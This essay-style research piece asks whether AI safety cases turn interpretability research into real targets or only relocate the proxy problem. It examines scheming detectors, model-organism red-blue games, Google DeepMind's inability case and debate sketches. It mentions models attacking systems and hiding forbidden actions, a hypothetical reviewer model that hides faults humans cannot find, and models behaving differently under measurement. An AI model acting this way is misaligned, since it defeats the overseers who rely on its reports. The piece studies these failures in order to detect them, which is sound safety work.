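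The condition that a result must change a decision fits safety evidence less well. Suppose a developer plans to release a model after behavioural tests, and an interpretability check then also finds nothing wrong. The check doesn't change the decision to release, but it may have given the developer confidence it needed. A misleading tool can also change decisions easily. Requiring experimental support for the action guards against that, but someone still has to decide how much support is enough.

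Anthropic's interpretability team now judges much of its work by how soon it will help. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

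Apollo Research predicted in 2024 that safety cases would need interpretability once models could scheme without revealing it in writing. Anthropic's team reached much the same priority by watching what its models did. That counts against the idea that researchers need safety cases to find the right topics, although Apollo's prediction came two years earlier.

Setting a deadline doesn't determine how well a tool has to work. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. To decide when they would be reliable enough, someone has to work out what the other defences would miss, which is part of writing a safety case.

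### Understanding without a fixed use

Some researchers think understanding AI is worth pursuing even if nobody can say how that understanding will be used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the current ignorance of how AI systems work is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He hopes researchers can end it before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post gave a stronger reason for leaving the use of research open. They argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and that a demand for results within ten years might have discouraged them. The commenter also feared that most of the AI safety field had stopped trying to solve the whole problem. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and a third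 replied that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that people now worry about. Newton and Darwin are also successes chosen in hindsight, like the examples in the argument for use-inspired basic research.

In a more recent example from interpretability, researchers built SAEs because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons and have to be untangled before anyone can study them. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence. The classic case was the image model InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B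 have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

If Cammarata is right, the networks that SAE researchers spent years trying to disentangle were not very entangled. Proxy tasks had shown that SAEs often did worse than simpler methods. They had not shown that the reason for building SAEs might be mistaken, which Cammarata found by studying neurons for many months.

This is good evidence for leaving some researchers free to explore, but weaker evidence that the results will make models safe. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the essay an important advance but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Cammarata's 90% measures how many neurons people can describe, not how often those descriptions would reveal a harmful plan.

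Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should do undirected research, but they disagree about how much. They think such research is already too common, because many researchers enjoy it most. They advise researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then show that the findings help with some objective task, even one chosen afterwards. They say researchers who have found no such task should extend the period only once. That rule might have ended Cammarata's project. Lindsey's team, which Nanda and colleagues consider unusually good at exploratory work, follows a looser version and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

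### Will the cases arrive in time?

All these standards can guide research even if no one completes a safety case, and some researchers doubt that anyone will. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance cases if very powerful AI arrives within about four years. Such cases would require companies to protect their models from the most capable state hackers and greatly reduce the risk of scheming, and Greenblatt expected them to do neither in time. Greenblatt also doubted that a company without a good safety case would slow down on its own.

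Joshua Clymer, who led work on the framework that divides safety cases into categories such as inability and control, has also come to think that published safety cases are more work than they are worth for now and that risk reports are a better format. Clymer expected at least five years to pass before anyone could make a high-assurance argument that dramatically superhuman AI is safe.

Greenblatt worries more specifically that researchers will build tests that matter only if the model passes. The company would cite a pass in its safety case but might not change what it does after a fail. Greenblatt would prefer research that produces evidence of danger clear enough to convince other people.

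The two aims need different detectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that a detector catches 15% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the detector finds nothing, the chance of misalignment falls only to about 8.7%, which is almost useless for a safety case. If it raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 63%, which is a good reason to stop and investigate.

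This detector misses 85% of misaligned models, and researchers working towards a safety case would try to lower that rate. Researchers who expected the company to release the model anyway might do better to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%. The detector would miss just as many misaligned models, but an alarm would then mean a 94% chance that the model is misaligned, which is much harder for a company to dismiss.

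The usual reply is that researchers can learn from a safety case without finishing it. Anthropic found gaps in its safeguards by writing a risk report that fell short of a full case. Clymer says that thinking about safety cases drew attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in deployment, and to the possible remedy of using many AI models that don't all fail in the same way. This is a good defence of using safety cases to choose research topics, but a weaker defence of detailed thresholds, since a threshold has little effect if no company will hold back a model that misses it.

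### Arguing for a conclusion

Greenblatt also objects that writing a safety case harms researchers' judgement by putting them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Safety engineers know this problem. Feakins and colleagues call documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". They reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants developers to do instead.

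That helps, but the writers usually still work for a company that wants to release the model. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the British Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases. They add that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

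The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case produced counter-cases, which suggests that this kind of review is still worth trying. Research teams could similarly pay a second group to look for flaws in each result before anyone cites it in a safety case.

### Decisions made before deployment

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. Two of the founding papers justify using safety cases by their record in other industries, but that justification no longer holds if researchers leave out what made safety cases work there.

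The main omission from AI safety case sketches is the design process. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models to aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. Testing an engine by firing birds into it is only one step in the argument that it is safe. In most AI sketches, the argument instead starts with a finished model and depends on whether tests reveal anything wrong with it.

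Research targets taken from such sketches have the same bias. They focus on better tests and detectors, and include little on how to change training data so that a model never learns dangerous biology, or on whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. If a safety case covered the whole process, interpretability researchers would have different work, such as finding which stage of training gave a model a bad goal.

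The criticism fits Anthropic's alarm and the cyber template better than the debate sketch, whose first claim is about training. The comparison with engines is also limited, because engineers can usually predict how a design change will affect an engine, while AI developers often have to train the model to find out. Until that changes, their safety cases will depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

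### Targets that are too narrow

A safety case normally supports one developer's decision about one system. After a model has caused harm, incident investigations such as those Lindsey describes may have to explain to the public what went wrong. A safety case could list the ability to investigate incidents as a safeguard, but its writers would have little reason to care how well the public understood the findings.

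*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends that AI developers give companies that build products on their models a safety case for the model itself, which those companies could use as one part of their own safety argument. Developers don't currently provide these.

Targets set while a field is young may also become obsolete. In its 2024 sketch, Anthropic asked how much data an SAE needs to learn every important feature. That question may no longer matter if researchers can read neurons directly. The sketch also required a detector to catch every model organism that defects, and this requirement would matter as much as before. Targets for what a tool must detect should therefore last longer than targets for how the tool works.

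Even a well-chosen target covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Researchers who only filled gaps in the sketches would have had no reason to look at neurons again. The main proposers don't ask researchers to limit themselves in this way. The greater risk is that funders or companies will treat a list of gaps as complete because it is the only one they have.

### Documents without understanding

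A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could not have produced it otherwise. In their August 2026 paper about understanding, Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and their co-authors think this is becoming less true. Developers are under pressure to work faster, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and AI can now write a coherent argument that no person has thought through.

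They propose assessing the understanding separately. Those responsible for a safety case must show that its argument is coherent, rests on evidence, fits what outsiders know, and uses simplifications that are true enough for the decision. Whoever makes the decision also signs a statement claiming to understand the argument well enough. To support this claim, the decision-maker must be able to explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and must list whatever remains unclear.

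They tried this on a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. Checking whether the understanding was sufficient led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They withdrew an inherited justification for code oversight, and asked how long the company would take to respond to a problem and what it would do about code in robots it had already shipped. An interpretability or evaluation researcher could use the company's response time to set a target for how early a monitor must detect sabotage.

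The evidence is limited because the team was trying out its own method, and nobody has yet taken the tests it designed for decision-makers. The team also attributes the improvements to the checks on understanding, so a company that wrote an ordinary safety case might not get those improvements.

One of the checks is useful well beyond safety cases. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is false but close enough to the truth for its purpose. The label on an SAE feature is one such simplification. "This feature stands for deception" is probably never exactly true, but it may be true enough to help an investigator decide which conversations to read first. The label would have to be much closer to the truth before a developer could release a model because the feature had stayed inactive.

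## Do safety cases fix research targets or only move the proxy problem?

A developer who relies on an approximate label needs to know how wrong it may be and how to detect the error. The same is true of every other result a safety case needs from researchers. A real target should therefore include the property to be shown, the level that is enough, and a check that the measurement tracks the property beyond the cases used to validate it.

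The limit on lead in drinking water is a target of this kind. The property is the concentration of lead, and the level in many countries is 10 micrograms per litre. Regulators can check a laboratory's measurements by sending it unfamiliar samples whose lead content they already know. Accurate results on the laboratory's own practice samples would not count as passing this check.

### Applying the test

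None of the three documents in the table meets all three conditions.

| Document | Names the property? | Says what level is enough? | Checks new cases? | Where the proxy returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interpretability sketch | Yes: the alarm detects any reasoning consistent enough to cause harm | No: "high probability", without a number | Partly: a red team builds new model organisms | Realism of the model organisms |
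| Google DeepMind's scheming inability case | Partly: stealth and situational awareness, but "severe harm" and "basic" awareness lack definitions | Partly: pass marks and human scores, with little justification | No | Transfer from test tasks to deployment |
| Debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues | Yes: the share of wrong answers in use | No: ε has no value | Partly: debate continues during use, with the same kind of judge | Assumptions linking debate to truth |

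Missing numbers are the easier fault to fix, because someone could add them later without changing the argument of either sketch.

Of the three safety cases, only Google DeepMind's has numerical pass marks, but a model can fall below these thresholds without anyone knowing how far it is from being dangerous. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the company described the thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and warned readers to treat its human scores with caution. Few people had taken the tests, and their scores varied a lot.

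Testing the alarm on new cases is harder. Anthropic's red-blue game uses model organisms that the blue team has never seen, but people also planned the flaws in these models, so even a perfect record would not show that the alarm catches misalignment nobody planned.

The debate sketch has the same problem in a less obvious form. Asking people to judge every debate would be too slow, so an AI system imitates them. Developers have to show that this system isn't deliberately misrepresenting human judgement. Buhl and colleagues suggest an inability argument based on tests of skills such as deception. The debate sketch would then contain a small inability case, and developers would again have to show that low test scores mean the model lacks the ability in real use.

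### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose a developer wants an AI model to review code. Model A reports every fault it finds, while Model B reports only those the human reviewers could have found themselves. Researchers test for honesty using old code whose faults the reviewers have already found.

| Type of fault | Where it occurs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers could find it | Tests and deployment | Reports it | Reports it |
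| Reviewers could not find it | Deployment only | Reports it | Hides it |

The models give identical answers on every test, so the results can't change the odds between them:

odds of A over B after testing = odds before testing × P(pass if A) ÷ P(pass if B) = odds before testing × 1

If the developer thought there was a 10% chance that it had Model B, it should still think so after 10,000 perfect results. More tests of the same kind would only measure more precisely how the model handles faults that reviewers can find.

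These tests do not identify which mechanism the model uses, in the causal-inference sense of "identify". They can rule out a model that ignores faults at random, but they cannot distinguish A from B, so A and B remain in the same equivalence class.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up would not reveal a difference, but a magnet would. To tell Models A and B apart, the developer could use faults that the reviewers missed and that were found only when the software broke. A few dozen of these would be more informative than the 10,000 original tests.

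Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a mathematical version of this problem. An autoencoder has an encoder φ, which turns the model's activity a into features, and a decoder ψ, which turns them back. Training tries to make the reconstruction error small:

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖²

For any reversible way of mixing the features, T, replacing the encoder with T⁻¹∘φ and the decoder with ψ∘T leaves the error exactly the same, because the decoder undoes the mixing. If one solution has separate features for speech and music, an equally accurate one might have two features that each blend the two. An SAE also penalises having many features active at once, which rules out many blends, but several different solutions can still score about equally well. A feature labelled "deception" might therefore belong to one solution and be missing from another.

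Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a pragmatic proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the real goal. They use this to explain why classifiers built on SAE features got worse on unfamiliar data, arguing that the training data did not determine which features should generalise. The explanation is plausible, but it came after the failure, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their approach can predict failures in advance.

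A small experiment shows how several kinds of evidence can agree and still leave the important question open. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) searched three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for attention heads that seemed to hold the instruction to do a particular calculation. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between words. Removing the heads Quirke found damaged the model's answers, a simple classifier could read the task from the heads' activity, and restoring the original activity in the prompt often repaired most of the damage.

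Quirke then copied the activity into a different prompt. If a head held the instruction "add these times", copying its activity into a subtraction problem should make the model add. In the clearest example, copying raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying from a prompt that asked for the same calculation as the target raised that log-probability by 1.34, so the effect wasn't specific to addition. None of the eight representative cases that had passed the repair test passed this one.

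The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also could not show that the method would always detect a transferable instruction, so it may have missed one. The result still matters for Anthropic's sketch, because Quirke's heads passed tests much like the ones meant to validate the sketch's alarm.

### Does the argument apply to safety cases?

The proxy problem remains, because writing a safety case doesn't change what the tests can distinguish. A model that fails Google DeepMind's awareness tests might be aware and choose not to act. The scores can't rule this out, just as the honesty tests can't distinguish Model A from Model B.

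The format of a safety case does at least have a place to justify using a proxy. In the notation that Buhl and colleagues use, anyone who replaces a claim with a test has to add a side-claim explaining why the test captures what matters. But the side-claim needs evidence too, which usually comes from another test with its own side-claim.

The best reason to think that safety cases only move the proxy problem is that the new proxy is hard to validate. Researchers can't measure whether a model is safe, so they measure whether an alarm catches model organisms. To rely on that measure, they have to know whether the model organisms resemble real misaligned models. To find out, they need some confirmed examples of real misaligned models, which the alarm was supposed to find.

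Moving the proxy problem could make it harder to notice. A developer might report that its alarm won 50 rounds of the red-blue game, and most readers would not ask how the red team chose its opponents. Researchers might then spend years improving that score, as they did with reconstruction.

But if this argument relies only on the existence of other explanations, it applies equally to bridges and vaccines, because any finite set of test results fits more than one explanation. Engineers still build bridges because they can rule out the credible explanations under which the bridge would collapse. A safety case has to do the same for explanations under which the model would cause serious harm.

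Developers also don't always need to know which mechanism a model uses. Joshi and colleagues note that different tasks need different strengths of identification. A tool that classifies activity as harmful or harmless only has to keep those two groups separable, even if it mixes up the concepts within each group. A tool for editing a single fact has to isolate that fact. Anthropic's alarm may therefore need weaker identification than the part of its sketch that changes what a model believes about a test.

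Another option is to limit how people use the model. If reviewers gave it only code in which they could find every fault themselves, Models A and B would be equally safe. The developer still wouldn't know which one it had, but the difference would no longer matter. The developer would also lose much of the model's benefit, since people mainly want help with faults they can't find.

### What moving the problem can achieve

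The best reply is that the remaining gap may be narrower than the original, written down, open to outside criticism, and testable on its own. All of this is true of the three documents to some extent, but not of every part.

The debate sketch has the clearest example of a narrower gap. Researchers disagree about how to define scheming, let alone measure it. Buhl and colleagues instead want evidence that the model hasn't passed up substantial reward during training. Getting that evidence is still an unsolved problem, but researchers can work on it without agreeing on what scheming is.

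They also remove the need for one measurement. Because they can't tell where the judges will fail or how harmful the resulting mistakes will be, they assume that every mistake does as much damage as a skilled adversary could cause. Developers then only have to count mistakes, without estimating how serious each one is, but they can tolerate far fewer.

The consequences of a false assumption also matter. If debate's stability assumption fails, the model becomes less useful but not more dangerous, so moving the gap to that assumption is an improvement even if nobody solves the stability problem.

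Other parts of the sketch are no narrower than before. Someone still has to show that an exhaustive debate would reach the truth about research questions whose answers nobody can check, which is close to the problem debate was meant to solve. Even the focus on missed rewards rests on what Buhl and colleagues describe as mostly a hunch that they are the main way training could go wrong.

The Google DeepMind case shows the value of writing assumptions down. The reviewers attached about 20 defeaters to specific claims in the published diagram, and Google DeepMind had already noted half of them. The reviewers also suggested repairs for many of the defeaters, such as either running the stealth tests on the whole deployed agent or narrowing the claim to the model alone. Either repair would be a definite task, and an outside team could check whether it had been done.

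A safety case can still list doubts without addressing them. Google DeepMind considered its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. A company could keep publishing longer lists of doubts for years while deploying more capable models.

Some gaps are also easier to test in isolation than others. Researchers can measure the biases of human judges in mathematics without building the rest of the debate system, and test how well a company's reviewers catch sabotage without knowing whether any model would attempt it. The realism of model organisms is much harder to test because nobody has a good set of real cases for comparison.

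### Measurement in other sciences

Physicists faced a similar circular problem when they tried to measure temperature. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could trust. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is a history of how they solved this problem.

Early instruments called thermoscopes had no scale and could show only that one thing was warmer than another. People trusted them partly because they agreed with the sense of touch. Later, people trusted the instruments more than their hands. Lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, but the instrument gives the same reading.

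Early thermoscopes also had an identifiability problem. They were open to the air, so the liquid could move because of a change in either temperature or air pressure. In 1654 the Grand Duke of Tuscany built a sealed thermometer, which largely ruled out air pressure as an explanation. This was progress even though nobody yet had a good theory of heat.

Thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water still disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault looked for the type of thermometer whose readings varied least from one instrument to another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. This was a good reason to stop relying on mercury for precise work at high temperatures,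 though it didn't prove that air thermometers were right.

Physicists later used thermodynamics to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, and then used the theory to correct the gas thermometers that had helped them develop it. This circularity did not stop them, because each round started with better measurements than the last.

Interpretability researchers could use Regnault's test now. They could train five detectors of the same design on different sets of model organisms, then apply all five to a new model. If the detectors disagreed, at least one would be wrong, and the researchers could learn this without knowing whether the model was misaligned. Joshi and colleagues similarly think it is easier to check whether methods agree than whether any of them is right. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, since all five detectors could miss the same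 thing.

The comparison with temperature is optimistic in some ways. Physicists had freezing and boiling water as reference points, whereas AI researchers have no model that everyone accepts as a naturally occurring strategic deceiver. AI models may also behave differently when they are being measured, which water does not. And the progression from thermoscopes to a thermodynamic scale took about 250 years, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

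Psychology is a closer comparison, because anxiety and intelligence have no fixed reference point like a boiling point either. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to validate a test when no single outcome defines the trait. Researchers form a theory of the trait, use it to make many predictions, and check them against people's scores. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may need revising. This is known as construct validity, and the outside reviewers named it as one of their main disputes with Google DeepMind's evidence.

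In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a practical check: measuring several traits by several methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ. They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits that use the same method.

Evaluation researchers could try this on situational awareness. Nine of Google DeepMind's eleven awareness tasks require the model to change a configuration file, so a low score might only mean that the model is bad at editing such files. Researchers could measure awareness and persistence in a few dozen models, testing each trait with configuration tasks and with a quite different method. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the two measures of awareness correlated at 0.3, while awareness and persistence correlated at 0.8 when both were measured with configuration tasks. The configuration tasks would then mostly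 be measuring skill with configuration files.

Psychologists still argue about what some of their most widely used tests measure, so these methods don't guarantee success. But researchers can use them to discover that a test is bad before anyone relies on it.

### Telling progress from relocation

The best evidence of progress would be better results on cases not used to develop the method. Suppose a detector catches 95% of model organisms made with familiar training recipes and 40% of those that an independent team makes with a new recipe. If the figures a year later are 99% and 42%, researchers have mostly become better at their own test. If they are 93% and 75%, the detector has improved on the new recipe, which is the result that matters, even though its score on familiar recipes has fallen.

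The independent team would need a new recipe each year and should keep the new model organisms secret until the developers submit the final version of their detector.

Researchers could also list the other explanations for a detector's scores and record which ones they have ruled out. A lie detector, for example, might be responding to words about lying, to fictional villains, or to prompts that look artificial. Passing a test that separates one of these from real deception narrows the gap between what the scores measure and real deception, but two years of higher scores without researchers ruling out any more explanations probably doesn't.

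Another sign is whether a bad result would change a developer's claims. Before testing whether its model organisms are realistic, the developer could state which claims it would withdraw if the detector failed on new ones. To dismiss a failure because the new model organisms were unrealistic, it would need to have said beforehand what counts as realistic.

Real incidents are the most convincing new cases, because nobody designed the misbehaviour to suit a test. If a company had saved the model's internal activity, it could run an older detector on the incident and see whether it would have flagged the misbehaviour. But the company would only know about incidents that someone had noticed, so a detector could catch all of them and still miss misbehaviour that people also miss.
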